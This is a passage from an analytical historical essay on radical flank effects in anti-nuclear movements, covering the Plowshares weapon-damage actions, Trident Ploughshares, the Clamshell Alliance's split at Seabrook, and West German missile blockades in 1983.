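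Hostile reporting is also missing from most of the experiments. About a third of the *Daily Mail*'s articles on Just Stop Oil used the term "eco-zealots". Testori (2026), in *Do Words Matter*, treats the effect of such loaded language separately from how people compare two factions. For a newspaper reader, the two are hard to separate, because someone who sees the word "zealots" in every report may never compare the group with a more moderate one.

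### What carries over to the anti-nuclear sit-downs

The Committee of 100's sit-downs were milder than most of the tactics in the experiments, since protesters threw no stones and injured no guards. A smaller gap between radicals and moderates should mean less contrast, and probably less guilt by association, since the moderates' losses in France grew with the extremity of the action. The nearest modern comparisons are the office occupation and transport blockade in France, where the moderates gained nothing, and the M25 protests, where they gained very little. But how radical a tactic seems depends on what people are used to. Mass arrests of respectable citizens were unfamiliar in 1961 and may have shocked newspaper readers as much as a motorway blockade did sixty years later.

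CND's own demand was also an obstacle to public support. Simpson and colleagues gave their lawful groups mild aims, such as educating the public, whereas only about a fifth of the public supported CND's unilateralism. In the animal rights experiment, a group lost eight times as much support by making a radical demand as a lawful group gained from the presence of radical groups. If unilateralism put people off to anything like that degree, sit-downs by another group could not have made CND popular.

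The experiments also make sure participants know there are two groups by giving each its own name and description, and Dasch and colleagues excluded people who failed questions about what they had read. The British public had no such help. Many people seem to have confused CND with the militants in both the 1960s and the 1980s, so they would have had little basis for contrasting the two.

The flat polls of the early 1960s are about what we would expect from these studies, since several of the experiments found no change in support for the cause. Even a poll about CND itself might have missed a flank effect, because a gain of 0.14 standard deviations would raise an organization's approval from 20 to about 24 percent, close to the smallest change that two ordinary polls can reliably detect.

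CND was inconsistent in its stance toward the radicals, which was what mattered in Austria. In 1961 its chairman attacked the direct actionists while its conference congratulated them, and by 1983 CND was inviting people to blockade Greenham. The Austrian result suggests that CND was then giving up any benefit it might have had from looking moderate beside the camp, yet its membership was near its peak.

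One reason may be that an organization can grow by recruiting people who already agree with it, without winning over anyone else. In MORI's January 1983 poll, Labour supporters responded to Greenham much more warmly than Conservatives did. The American sympathizers studied by Dasch and colleagues and the left-leaning German commenters warmed to the moderates when radicals were in the news. Even at its height, CND's membership was only about one British adult in 400, so a slight warming among the millions who opposed cruise missiles could have brought in that many members without showing up in a national poll.

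## Damage to weapons by small groups: the Plowshares actions

Plowshares activists, who hammer on weapons and then wait for the police, have usually acted in groups of fewer than ten, whereas the Committee of 100 wanted thousands of people to join its sit-downs. The sociologist Sharon Erickson Nepstad counted about 200 participants in nearly 80 actions since 1980, fewer than three a year, in *Religion and War Resistance in the Plowshares Movement* (2008). Most of the Americans were Roman Catholics. Their sentences typically ran from one to two years, and the longest was 18 years.

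A movement this small can hardly compete with moderate organizations for members or money. It could still help or hurt them if news of its actions changed what outsiders thought of other opponents of nuclear weapons.

### From draft files to nose cones

The method came from Catholic opponents of the Vietnam War. In October 1967 the priest Philip Berrigan and three other men poured blood over draft records in Baltimore. The following May he and eight others, including his brother Daniel, a Jesuit, burned draft files with homemade napalm at Catonsville, Maryland, in front of film crews they had tipped off. Nepstad cites an estimate of 53 such raids between 1968 and 1972. The raids had some practical effect because the records existed only on paper and officials could not easily replace them.

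On September 9, 1980, the Berrigans and six others walked into the General Electric plant in King of Prussia, Pennsylvania, with the morning shift, using fake employee cards. They carried household hammers and baby bottles filled with their own blood. In an unlocked room they found nose cones for the Mark 12A, the vehicle that carried a Minuteman missile's warhead back through the atmosphere. They dented two of the cones and poured blood on blueprints and work orders. Then they knelt, said the Lord's Prayer and sang hymns until the police came. The name Plowshares comes from the prophet Isaiah, who wrote of nations beating their swords into plowshares.

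The Plowshares Eight hoped that their trial would start a public debate, as the draft raids had. They also wanted a court to rule that nuclear weapons were illegal. They argued that the law established at the Nuremberg trials prohibited mass killing, and therefore any weapon designed for it. During the trial, in February 1981, police arrested four of them again for going back into the plant.

The judge did not accept their argument, and the jury convicted them of burglary, conspiracy and criminal mischief. Some accounts give their sentences as five to ten years, others as 18 months to ten years. An appeal court overturned the convictions, but Pennsylvania's Supreme Court restored them in 1985 by four votes to three, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985). In 1990 a court put the eight on probation after considering the time they had already spent in prison.

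Many later actions followed the same plan. The American activists prepare in small, trusted groups and tell almost nobody, because prosecutors can bring conspiracy charges against people who merely knew about an action in advance. In October 2002, three Dominican nuns cut through two gates at a missile silo in Colorado. They hammered on the silo and on the tracks that move its lid, then poured their blood in the shape of a cross. Nearly an hour passed before Air Force personnel arrived. The judge barred the nuns from using international law in their defense. One of them, Carol Gilbert, testified that she had known her little hammer would not stop the missile. The judge sentenced them to between 30 and 41 months in prison.

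### Whether breaking a weapon is violence

Plowshares activists say that damaging a weapon is not violence because violence means harm to people, and a nuclear weapon exists only to cause such harm. *Two Wars and No Peace in Sight*, a Religion Dispatches interview with Nepstad, reports that Catholic activists used to ask their critics whether it would have been violent to dismantle the gas chambers at Auschwitz. They also cite the gospel story in which Jesus drives the moneychangers out of the Temple.

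The Auschwitz question is a good reply to the claim that destroying property is always violent. It is less persuasive as a defense of hammering on missiles, because many people believe that nuclear weapons prevent wars, and nobody could say that of a gas chamber. Those people may think that damaging a missile puts lives at risk. One Catholic newspaper reader objected in 1981 that such actions could upset the balance of power and make war more likely.

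Another objection is that a break-in can frighten or endanger people even if the intruders intend no harm. The Christian Science Monitor's *Berrigans face charges over damage to warheads* reported an allegation that the eight had restrained a guard, and the initial charges included assault. Thomas Merton, a monk whom many Catholic pacifists looked to as a spiritual guide, at first praised the Berrigans' draft raids but later wrote that the one at Catonsville "frightened more than edified".

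Secrecy also troubles followers of Gandhi, because he believed activists should tell their opponents what they planned to do. Nepstad says that the peace movement has never settled the argument. She thinks the answer depends largely on the spirit of a campaign, so even a traditional Gandhian tactic becomes violent if the aim is to humiliate an opponent. Newspaper readers cannot apply this test as activists can, because they cannot see the spirit behind an action. A Catholic newspaper in Philadelphia dismissed the King of Prussia action as one of several "deliberately destructive forays into private property". Readers in the experiments on radical flanks also disliked groups that destroyed property, although most of those groups had threatened or hurt people as well.

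### How the movement lasted

Between 2000 and 2003, Nepstad spent time at Jonah House, a Baltimore community founded by the Berrigans and their allies, and at activist retreats in the eastern United States. She then mailed a survey to participants and interviewed some of them. The totals were 54 surveys and 35 interviews, according to a review of her book in Times Higher Education. She did not interview anyone in prison or awaiting trial, and people who had left the movement are probably underrepresented.

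She argues that the American movement has survived mainly because its members live together. They pool their money and live in voluntary poverty, so they have no salary or mortgage to worry about when they go to prison, and the others look after their families. Nearly 60 percent of those she surveyed had spent at least a year in a Catholic Worker house, one of a network of communities that feed and shelter the poor. About a third were or had been members of religious orders.

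Plowshares activists also judge themselves by whether they have been faithful to God's will. Many of them quote a letter in which Merton told a young activist, "Do not depend on the hope of results." Failure does not discourage people who never expected to succeed and gives them little reason to change their methods. For this reason, Nepstad (2004) argues in *Disciples and Dissenters* that theories of protest are wrong when they assume that activists choose whatever tactic works best.

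Her later work is more critical. She argues that the activists repeated the same ritual until it became stale and the public lost interest. They also cut themselves off from people who could have put pressure on politicians. Philip Berrigan ended his affiliation with two religious peace groups, the Catholic Peace Fellowship and Clergy and Laity Concerned, because he thought them too reformist. When radicals repeatedly distance themselves from moderates, the moderates are less likely to be blamed for the radicals' actions.

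### Sweden and Britain

*Strategic Changes and Cultural Adaptations* (Nepstad and Vinthagen, 2008) compares the Plowshares branches in Sweden and Britain. Per Herngren, a Swede who had helped damage a missile launcher in Florida in 1984, introduced Plowshares actions to Sweden after the United States deported him. Swedish activists dropped most of the religious elements. One group tried using pig's blood, but the smell made the guard dogs aggressive. Unlike the Americans, the Swedes told the police and the weapons manufacturers in advance that they were planning an action.

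The Swedes wanted a larger movement but disagreed about how much to ask of people. Their first summer camp, in 1992, drew 200 people, some for only a day. Attendance fell to 60 the next year, when organizers required a week's stay, and to 25 in 1995, when they required three weeks and expected everyone to take direct action. A commune they had founded in 1989 broke down because of personal quarrels. In 1995 they set up an ordinary membership organization, which attracted 150 to 200 people, but its members disagreed over whether to hold talks with the arms manufacturer Bofors, among other things. The organization closed in 2000.

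The first Plowshares activists in Britain copied the Americans closely. Two men who hammered on an American F-111 bomber at Upper Heyford in 1990 went to prison for 15 months. In 1996, three women damaged a military jet that British Aerospace was about to send to Indonesia, whose army had killed about 200,000 people in East Timor. They left a video at the scene that documented their earlier, lawful attempts to stop the shipment. The police took the video as evidence, so the jury saw it. The women argued that they had broken the law to prevent a greater crime, and the jury acquitted them.

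The fourth defendant in that trial was Angie Zelter, who had started the Snowball fence-cutting campaign in the 1980s. She later planned Trident Ploughshares, a campaign against Britain's Trident nuclear submarines, which are based at Faslane in Scotland. She borrowed the Committee of 100's idea of finding a hundred people who would commit in advance. In August 1998 several hundred people gathered at Faslane, and police arrested more than a hundred. Most participants blocked roads or trespassed, and a typical penalty was a £50 fine. By its own count, the campaign led to 2,240 arrests within ten years. British activists who kept to the American model carried out four actions in a decade.

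Nepstad and Vinthagen note that organizers in both countries had made the movement more secular and less demanding to join. They explain the different results mainly by the order of events. Zelter's group wrote the rules first and then recruited people who accepted them, while the Swedes recruited before agreeing on rules and then quarrelled. This is plausible, and Vinthagen, who co-founded the Swedish movement, knew the quarrels well. But two cases cannot rule out other explanations. Britain had nuclear submarines to protest against and a forty-year tradition of sit-downs, while Sweden had no nuclear weapons. Trident Ploughshares also grew by largely giving up damage to weapons, so its growth is weak evidence about whether that tactic attracts support.

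### The Freeze campaign's growth, 1980–1983

If the Plowshares activists seriously harmed any moderate organization, it was most likely the Nuclear Freeze campaign, which was trying to win over middle-class Americans and members of Congress at the same time. Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* dates Randall Forsberg's proposal to 1979, so the campaign's central idea was older than the King of Prussia action. In November 1980, two months after the action, voters in western Massachusetts endorsed a freeze in a local referendum.

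The Freeze campaign then grew quickly. In Washington, Archbishop James Hickey endorsed it in March 1982, according to a newspaper clipping held by the Reagan Library (2021). A list of arms control experts published by the Federation of American Scientists included William Colby, a former director of the CIA. In June, as many as a million people marched in New York against the arms race. That fall, the Freeze won most of its statewide referendums. On May 4, 1983, the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate did not.

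Plowshares activists carried out only a handful of actions in those years. The Freeze's record is hard to reconcile with a large negative effect, but it is not evidence of a positive one either, because the Reagan administration is a much better explanation for the movement's growth. The administration was building up nuclear forces, and some of its officials talked as if a nuclear war could be won. A sociologist quoted in *Time* said that Reagan had "terrified not only the Russians, but the Americans too".

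Opponents of the Freeze campaign do not seem to have made much use of the Plowshares activists in their attacks. In November 1982 Reagan attacked the Freeze by saying that foreign agents had helped instigate the big demonstrations, though he allowed that most participants were sincere. The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal* printed the attack alongside a reply from Forsberg. Priests who had broken into a missile factory and admitted it might have been an easier target than alleged foreign agents. Members of Congress who declined to support the Freeze objected to the proposal itself, which they called unworkable, rather than to the people associated with it.

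There is little direct evidence of how leaders of the Freeze or SANE regarded the hammering. Some Freeze campaigners later turned to civil disobedience. An activist's recollection in *Ballot Measures, Protests and Satire Groups* (2014) describes how three of them met at a Hiroshima Day protest at the Nevada test site in 1985. The Soviet Union had just suspended its nuclear tests, and they were annoyed that the American movement was too busy collecting signatures to respond. They decided to call people to the test site to break the law. By this account, they were reacting to the limits of petitioning and chose a form of protest that many more people could join than a Plowshares action.

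### The bishops and the Catholic press

Catholic bishops were the moderates with the closest connection to the Plowshares activists, many of whom were priests or nuns. In May 1983 the American bishops voted 238 to 9 for *The Challenge of Peace*, a pastoral letter condemning nuclear war. Time's *Bishops and the Bomb* reports that in November 1980, two months after the King of Prussia action, they had authorized a committee to start work on the letter.

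The bishops had begun to criticize nuclear deterrence before the Plowshares actions, although the timing of their letter suggests a link. In a 1976 document they called deterrence immoral because it depended on a threat to annihilate a whole population. In 1979 a cardinal told a Senate committee on their behalf that it would be wrong to use nuclear weapons or even to declare an intent to do so. *Bishop Thomas Gumbleton and Pax Christi USA's Contribution* (Fahey, 2022) traces the letter to work that began in 1976, much of it by Pax Christi, a lawful Catholic peace organization. Fifty-seven bishops belonged to Pax Christi, and one of them sat on the five-man drafting committee. *Time* adds that growing antinuclear feeling in Europe and the United States strengthened the bishops' commitment after 1980.

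According to Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say "No" to Nuclear Arms*, the bishops' letter upheld the "just war" tradition, under which nations may defend themselves by force within limits. Plowshares activists wanted the church to abandon that tradition. The bishops were much closer to the Freeze, whose proposal 155 of them had signed, according to Crisis Magazine.

The best evidence on Catholic opinion comes from the historian Penelope Adams Moon, whose work Nepstad summarizes. Moon read editorials and readers' letters in Catholic periodicals about the draft raids and the later Plowshares actions. In the 1960s, many writers were outraged that priests broke the law at all. By the 1980s there were far fewer articles and letters, and most of them debated nuclear weapons instead. The Philadelphia newspaper that disliked the break-in also called it naive to suggest that the United States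 scrap its weapons unilaterally. The Freeze asked both superpowers to stop building nuclear weapons, which gave readers who agreed with the newspaper a more acceptable proposal. This could have produced a contrast effect, but nobody measured whether it did.

Moon thinks the bishops' statements against nuclear weapons made Catholic protest less objectionable. If so, the moderates improved the radicals' reputation, which is the reverse of a radical flank effect. She also suggests that church officials may have kept the actions out of diocesan newspapers because they did not want Catholics to associate the bishops' position with Philip Berrigan, who had secretly married a nun, and Daniel Berrigan, who had gone into hiding to avoid prison. This is a guess about motives, and budget cuts had also reduced the number of independent Catholic papers. But leaving the actions out would have been an easy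 way for bishops to keep their distance without starting a public quarrel like the one between Collins and Russell.

Even a good survey would probably have missed any effect on the wider public. The American activists kept their plans secret, so pollsters could not have interviewed people beforehand, as Social Change Lab did before the M25 protests. The actions were few, scattered and only briefly in the news. The week of disruption on the M25 was linked to only a tiny change in support for a moderate group, and any effect from damaging a few nose cones would have been much harder to detect.

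### Greenock, Y-12 and Kings Bay

The later actions had clearer effects on courts and security. In June 1999 Zelter and two other Trident Ploughshares activists, Ulla Roder and Ellen Moxley, boarded a floating laboratory in a Scottish loch and threw its computers and papers into the water. The laboratory did research for the Trident submarines. At their trial in Greenock that October, the sheriff (the judge in such a court) instructed the jury to acquit them. She accepted that they had acted believing that Trident was illegal.

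Scotland's chief prosecutor could not overturn the acquittals, but he asked a higher court to rule on the legal questions they raised. In 2001 that court held that the deployment of Trident did not break international law and that people could not use such a claim to justify damaging property. The three women stayed free, but later defendants had a weaker case. Nepstad and Vinthagen say that Trident Ploughshares' acquittals brought some legal recognition that weapons of mass destruction are unlawful, but the 2001 ruling removed most of that recognition.

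They also credit the campaign with influencing Scottish opinion. In a 2001 poll, 51 percent of Scots viewed a forthcoming Trident protest favorably and 24 percent opposed it. By 2007, polls put opposition to Trident at between 58 and 70 percent, and the Scottish Parliament voted 71 to 16 against replacing it. But the two sets of polls asked different questions, so they do not show that opposition grew. The Scottish National Party, a longstanding opponent of nuclear weapons, had also just come to power. The 2001 poll does suggest that illegal protest need not be unpopular where most people already dislike the weapons. British opinion of the Greenham women in 1983 had been much less favorable.

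The most embarrassing action for the American government came on July 28, 2012. Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two men, Greg Boertje-Obed and Michael Walli, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reached a building that stored highly enriched uranium. They hung banners, poured blood and spray-painted slogans on the walls. The federal agency in charge called the breach unprecedented. The security contractor halted weapons work for a week and retrained its guards.

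Nuclear proliferation experts used the break-in to argue that the government should guard its uranium better and rely less on private contractors. This is about as close as any Plowshares action has come to a visible positive flank effect, since a radical action gave people with a more moderate demand a chance to press it. However, the experts wanted safer storage, while the three activists wanted to abolish the weapons.

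In 2013 a jury convicted all three of sabotage and damage to property. Rice received 35 months in prison and the two men 62 months each. In 2015 an appeals court reversed the sabotage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that the three intended to interfere with the country's ability to fight or defend itself. They went free after about two years in prison. The ruling made it harder to treat symbolic damage as sabotage, but it left the property convictions in place.

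On April 4, 2018, the fiftieth anniversary of Martin Luther King's assassination, seven activists entered the Kings Bay submarine base in Georgia. They hammered on a display model of a missile, poured blood on the base's seal and hung a banner about Trident. A base spokesman said they had not endangered anyone or any military equipment. A jury convicted all seven in October 2019. Stephen Kelly, a Jesuit, received a 33-month sentence but had already spent 30 months in jail. The court ordered the group to pay about $33,500 for the damage. The Nuclear Resister's *Criminalized for Obeying a Higher Law* (2025) counts 21 Plowshares actions aimed at Trident.

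## Disputes over escalation: Seabrook and West Germany

The seven activists who entered Kings Bay could decide among themselves whether hammering on a missile counted as violence, but a group that wants thousands of people to break the law together has to get all of them to accept the same answer. If some members want to go further than the rest, they can become a radical flank within a group that itself began as the radical flank of a movement.

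Pressure to escalate often follows an early success. A first mass arrest makes the news, but the police learn how to handle the next one, and the same action then achieves less. Some members decide they need a more forceful tactic, while others fear it would lose them public support. Those who refuse to escalate become the moderates, and outsiders may blame them for what the new militants do.

This happened in the late 1970s to the Clamshell Alliance, which opposed a nuclear plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire. Because Seabrook was a civilian power plant, the case is better evidence about how groups handle escalation than about how the public judges opponents of nuclear weapons. But the Alliance's methods later spread to the West German campaign against American missiles, where activists had a similar dispute in 1983.

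### The occupations of Seabrook

American opponents of nuclear power were already divided over tactics when the Clamshell Alliance formed in July 1976. Williams, in *Political Legitimacy and the Dynamics of Anti-Nuclear Protest in America*, describes one camp that lobbied Congress, promoted state ballot measures and intervened in licensing hearings, and another that took nonviolent direct action at the plants. The Clamshell's founders belonged to the second camp and argued that legal methods had not stopped a single plant.

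The Alliance hoped to repeat at Seabrook what protesters had done at Wyhl, in West Germany. In 1975, 28,000 people forced their way onto the site of a planned nuclear plant there and occupied it for more than a year, until the authorities gave up the project.

Downey's *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (1986) gives a detailed account of what followed. Downey traveled to New England five times in the late 1970s to attend the Alliance's meetings and one of its protests. In 1982 he interviewed former activists and copied more than 300 pages of the Alliance's files. The table gives his figures for the main actions.

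| Date | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 1976 | Two occupations, three weeks apart | 18 arrests, then 180 |
| April 30, 1977 | Occupation | 1,414 arrests |
| June 1978 | Legal rally on the site | More than 20,000 attended |
| October 1979 | Occupation attempt by a breakaway group | 400 police kept out 3,000 people and arrested nobody |
| May 1980 | Second attempt by the breakaway group | 900 police kept out 1,800 people |

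The people arrested in April 1977 refused bail, and the state held them in National Guard armories for two weeks before the governor agreed to release them on favorable terms. All of them were supposed to have attended a five-to-seven-hour training session on nonviolence. In the armories they made decisions by consensus, talking until nobody objected. The story made national news, and activists elsewhere founded about three dozen similar groups within a year. By 1979, according to Downey, "anti-nuclear" had become almost synonymous with direct action. Lawful opponents of nuclear power therefore had trouble being seen as a separate group, which any contrast effect requires.

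The Alliance planned a much larger occupation for June 1978, and by May more than 5,000 people had completed the training. The state, which wanted to avoid mass arrests, offered the site for a legal three-day rally. The offer came too late for the local groups to reach consensus on it. The Coordinating Committee accepted anyway, although its members were supposed only to pass on their regions' decisions. It feared that if it refused, the Alliance would lose its remaining support among local landowners, who were frightened of the occupation and controlled access to the site.

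The rally drew about 14 times as many people as the police had arrested the year before, but it did not disrupt construction of the plant. The state had found that it could weaken civil disobedience by permitting it. Members accused the committee of elitism, and some hinted that police agents were behind the decision.

### The quarrel over the fence

After the rally, members known as the "action faction" called for an occupation in which people would resist removal instead of waiting for arrest. They still described this as nonviolent. They had lost patience with civil disobedience because it depended on reporters and police cooperation. They thought it had worked in 1977 only because the authorities let people onto the site and then set bail too high.

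In January 1979 the Alliance's congress considered 55 proposals and passed none. More than 150 members met again that March in Worcester, Massachusetts, and spent a weekend on the decision-making rules. They agreed, by consensus, that a 90 percent majority could settle a hopeless deadlock. People cheered and hugged one another, but they had not resolved the argument about civil disobedience.

In June the action faction proposed cutting the fences around the plant and wearing helmets and gas masks. Opponents replied that cutting a fence was violent and that protective clothing would provoke the police. Plowshares activists would have rejected the first objection, and CND's general secretary took wire cutters to a fence himself six years later. The objectors were also in an awkward position because one of the Alliance's founders, Sam Lovejoy, had become famous in 1974 for toppling a weather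 tower at the site of another planned plant, in Massachusetts. He turned himself in, used his trial to debate nuclear power and was acquitted on a technicality. But Lovejoy had acted alone and accepted arrest, while the new plan involved thousands of people in gas masks facing a line of police.

Neither side had a 90 percent majority. The Alliance agreed to endorse the occupation if a separate organization ran it, so the action faction formed the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook, which made decisions by a 75 percent majority. At the Coalition's first occupation attempt, in October 1979, police officers who had removed their badges used water cannons, tear gas and, in some cases, clubs. Many first-time participants were so shocked that they wanted to return to civil disobedience. For the second attempt, in May 1980, the Coalition combined an occupation with a sit-down at the gates,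 and the police easily drove people off. The Coalition had stopped meeting by early 1982.

The Alliance, the moderate half of the split, did no better. A rally it held in June 1979 drew only several hundred people and left it deeply in debt. The rally came less than three months after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, so a lack of public concern is unlikely to explain the low turnout. The Dickinsonian quoted an activist in Austin, Texas, who said the accident had made people angrier and eager for dramatic action. She worried about "a tactical split in the movement" and thought more violent demonstrations could turn people against it.

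The quarrel itself caused much of the damage to the Alliance, as Collins said it had in CND. The Alliance had spent most of a year arguing about its own rules and had given up the tactic that made it famous. Guilt by association cannot explain the Alliance's collapse, because the rally failed four months before the Coalition's first clash with the police.

### Barkan's explanation and Downey's

The sociologist Steven Barkan published an early analysis of these disputes in *Social Problems* in 1979, describing the Alliance in 1978, before the split. As Downey summarizes it, Barkan argued that the Alliance lacked power because its activists, though skilled, were too few to seriously disrupt a nuclear plant, so it needed public support. It also needed solidarity among its members, but the tactics that won over the public tended to annoy the committed ones. The Alliance put public support first,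 and its members quarreled.

Downey thinks that Barkan may have confused cause and effect. He argues that the Alliance posed little threat because its members had ruled out more threatening tactics. They believed that industry and government used nuclear power to dominate ordinary people, and they wanted an organization in which nobody dominated anyone. Consensus and nonviolence were among the Alliance's goals, so members could not simply replace them when they stopped working.

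The decision to accept the legal rally fits Barkan's account well, since the committee was trying to keep the landowners' support. The Coalition's failures also support his account, because its members still could not get past 400 police officers after abandoning consensus and dropping the objection to cutting fences. A left-wing critique from March 1978 had predicted this, arguing that occupations attracted too few people to overpower the state (Marxists Internet Archive, 1978). By comparison, 28,000 people had occupied the site at Wyhl.

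Downey's account better explains why the rally caused so much anger. Many members objected less to the rally itself than to the committee deciding on it without them. If the Alliance had only been weighing public support against solidarity, it could have taken a vote, but it argued for nine months before adopting even an emergency voting rule. The Coalition would not give up nonviolence either, so it ran out of plans after its second defeat.

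Downey's argument also has weaknesses. To show that the Alliance had chosen to be harmless, he imagines 20,000 people gathering at Seabrook ready to use bombs. But the 20,000 who did gather had come to a legal rally, and few of them would have come to an armed one. He also applies a lenient test when he says that an account of this kind needs to be plausible but doesn't have to prove a cause. The two explanations are compatible on the main events. The Alliance's weakness made it hard to refuse the state's offer, and accepting was likely to split the group because of its members' beliefs.

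Neither dispute decided what happened to the plant. One of Seabrook's two planned reactors opened in 1990, and the owners canceled the other after years of financial trouble. *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* argues that the industry's decline had begun before the protests and helped cause them, so activists deserve little credit for the cancellation.

### Training for blockades in West Germany

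NATO planned to station new American missiles in West Germany at the end of 1983. *The Grassroots Network in Germany, 1972-1985* (Lyons, 2018) divides the opposition into two wings. The "traditional" wing consisted mainly of Social Democrats and groups close to the pro-Soviet Communist Party. It favored petitions and mass rallies, and wanted the movement to demand only that no new missiles be stationed. The "independent" wing included the Greens, various leftists and a network of nonviolent anarchists, and many of its members favored civil disobedience. In 1983 the two wings elected a national coordinating committee, though the traditional groups had more money and could bring more people to the meetings.

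Lyons sympathizes with the anarchists, who borrowed from Seabrook when they organized the first large blockade of a West German military base, at Grossengstingen in the summer of 1982. About 700 people blocked the base in shifts for a week. Each belonged to an affinity group, a small group that formed beforehand and acted together, and had to promise not to use violence against people. The organizers published a handbook of rules and shared their plans with the police and the army.

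The blockade took place without a violent confrontation, and people across the country copied it. In Stuttgart the number of nonviolent action groups rose from one to more than forty. By the fall of 1983 West Germany had perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 affinity groups and 300 to 500 people training them.

### The stones at Krefeld

On June 25, 1983, US Vice President George Bush visited Krefeld to celebrate 300 years of German emigration to the United States. Protesters threw stones at the police and at his motorcade, and police detained 134 people. About 20,000 others demonstrated peacefully elsewhere in the city. In *Krefeld protest*, a report for *The Christian Science Monitor*, Thatcher and Pond gave their impression, which was not based on a survey, that the officials had won the day and that the violent protesters "only alienated the Krefelders".

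North Rhine-Westphalia's interior ministry blamed the Krefeld riot on militant "autonomists", leftists who rejected the state and belonged to no party. Its annual report on extremism, *Verfassungsschutzbericht des Landes Nordrhein-Westfalen über das Jahr 1983*, put the number of rioters at about 1,000, some of them from other parts of the country. Neuer Weg (1983), an East German party journal with an obvious interest in embarrassing West Germany, claimed that a paid police informer had thrown stones to give the police a pretext. An informer could have helped to start the riot, but that would not explain why so many others took part.

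According to the ministry, the autonomists had only loose local groups and no national organization. The peace movement's leaders therefore had nobody to negotiate with or expel. Nonviolence training could not help either, because the people who threw stones did not sign up for it.

Some opponents of the missiles became more cautious. Berke (1983) interviewed two leaders of the West German writers' union that July for *Engelmann übt friedlichen Widerstand im Trainingscamp*. Bernt Engelmann, the union's national chairman, said that because of Krefeld it was keeping the details of its autumn protests secret, so that violent people could not join in. He still planned to take part in blockades and to train for them at a camp. Volker Degener, who led the union's regional branch and worked for the police in Bochum, opposed all lawbreaking, including blockades. Both men rejected violence, but they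 disagreed about whether a peaceful blockade was too close to it.

National leaders of the traditional wing at first sided with Degener. In mid-1983 they publicly warned that blockades could lead to violence. They directed this warning at the disciplined wing of the civil disobedience movement, which had thrown no stones. The blockade organizers replied that the charge was unfounded and that it helped the government isolate them.

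The federal interior minister, Friedrich Zimmermann, tried to erase the distinction between violence and nonviolence by declaring that "nonviolence is violence" because it involved breaking the law. According to the final part of Lyons's history (Divergences, 2018), Christian Democrats and conservative newspapers were also describing the peace movement, and especially the Greens, as violent and antidemocratic. Many activists responded by insisting that they opposed violence, which left Zimmermann's definition of it unchallenged.

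Zimmermann also wanted to write guilt by association into law. According to a newspaper report held by Papers Past, proposals that went to the cabinet would let police arrest anyone who refused to leave a demonstration that had turned violent. The only defense would be to prove that one had been trying to calm others. The governing parties had already agreed after the March election that the law needed changing, but Krefeld gave Zimmermann a useful example.

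### Mutlangen and the autumn demonstrations

In September about 150 well-known people joined a peace camp in blockading the American base at Mutlangen, which was due to receive Pershing II missiles. The protesters sat quietly, and the police left them alone. Lyons reports that the army had moved missiles from Mutlangen to another base the day before, so the blockade obstructed very little. When some participants suggested going beyond what the police allowed, others vetoed the idea. Most of the blockaders were pleased to have avoided a confrontation, but writers for the anarchist magazine *Grassroots Revolution* thought they had misunderstood civil disobedience.

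Police did not always treat peaceful protesters gently. The Press' *Protesters given drenching* (1983) describes another sit-down early that month at which police turned water jets on demonstrators they called "completely passive".

In October, tens of thousands of people took part in a week of blockades and related actions. Masked protesters stayed at the edges of several of them, according to The Press' *Riot squads braced for Bonn protest* (1983), but the only notable clash with police was at Bremerhaven, where officers used water cannons and detained 200 people. On October 22, hundreds of thousands demonstrated in Bonn, Hamburg, Stuttgart and other cities, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the governing Christian Democrats. The New York Times (1983) reported one act of violence that day, a bomb that was thrown into an empty part of a military intelligence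 school at Bad Ems and hurt nobody.

Large crowds still marched four months after the Krefeld riot, but the imminent arrival of the missiles would have drawn them in any case. The turnout is also poor evidence of how the riot affected undecided people, because they were the least likely to march. To measure that effect, pollsters would have had to ask the same questions about the peace movement just before and just after June 25.

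As the blockades spread, many leaders of the traditional wing who had warned against them began calling for nonviolent action too. Trade union officials adopted the term, and Social Democratic officials gave conditional support to symbolic blockades. If Krefeld had discredited all lawbreaking, cautious politicians would have distanced themselves from the blockades. The stone-throwers may even have made the blockaders look reasonable, but Divergences gives the simpler explanation that moderate leaders saw that blockades were popular and wanted to control them.

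### What discipline cost

The blockaders' rules gave reporters and politicians little violence to point to, but they also kept some people out. One participant complained that the Grossengstingen blockade suited only people with a good education or a lot of free time, and that farmers could not take part. Lyons thinks compulsory training probably scared others away. But Ulrich Bröckling, a trainer who criticized the system, said many people found the courage to break the law only because of the training.

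Rapid growth made the training worse. West Berlin went from four trainers to two or three dozen, many of whom had hardly any protest experience. They cut the sessions down to how to form a group and block a road. People who learned only this had no plan if the blockades failed.

The fear of being linked to violence also gave the police a way to divide the protesters. At Grossengstingen, officers visited the camp, copied the blockade plans and warned groups that "disruptors" wanted to sabotage the action. According to Lyons, some demonstrators seemed to trust the police more than one another. In fall 1983, Jo Leinen, a leader of the environmental movement, and others secretly negotiated with police officials to keep the large blockades peaceful. Independent activists were furious when they found out, much as Clamshell members had been about the legal rally.

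Organizers could reduce the risk more easily by keeping different kinds of protest apart. The huge New York march of June 1982 was legal and peaceful. Two days later, as The New York Times recalled, police arrested 1,566 people for blocking the United Nations missions of five nuclear powers. Holding the events separately meant that people could march without being near any arrests, and that those who wanted to break the law didn't need the marchers' consent.

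The West German movement shrank quickly after parliament approved the missiles in November 1983. Stuttgart's forty-odd affinity groups had fallen to six or seven by the following April. Many of the new activists had seen blockades as the way to stop the missiles, and they lost interest when the missiles came. Organizers still counted about 100,000 people at protests across the country on one day that Easter, according to Papers Past's *U.S. base guards fired shots, say protesters*, so rallies held up better than the blockading groups.

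The activists who remained escalated their tactics. In September 1984, between 1,500 and 2,000 people tried to obstruct NATO maneuvers near the East German border. They climbed onto tanks and damaged army equipment, and some ran from the police instead of accepting arrest. A few weeks earlier, the novelist Heinrich Böll and other prominent opponents of the missiles had published a letter asking everyone to abandon the plan because it targeted ordinary soldiers and could easily lead to violence. Böll had supported an earlier radical flank by offering to join blockades in 1983, but he publicly opposed this one.

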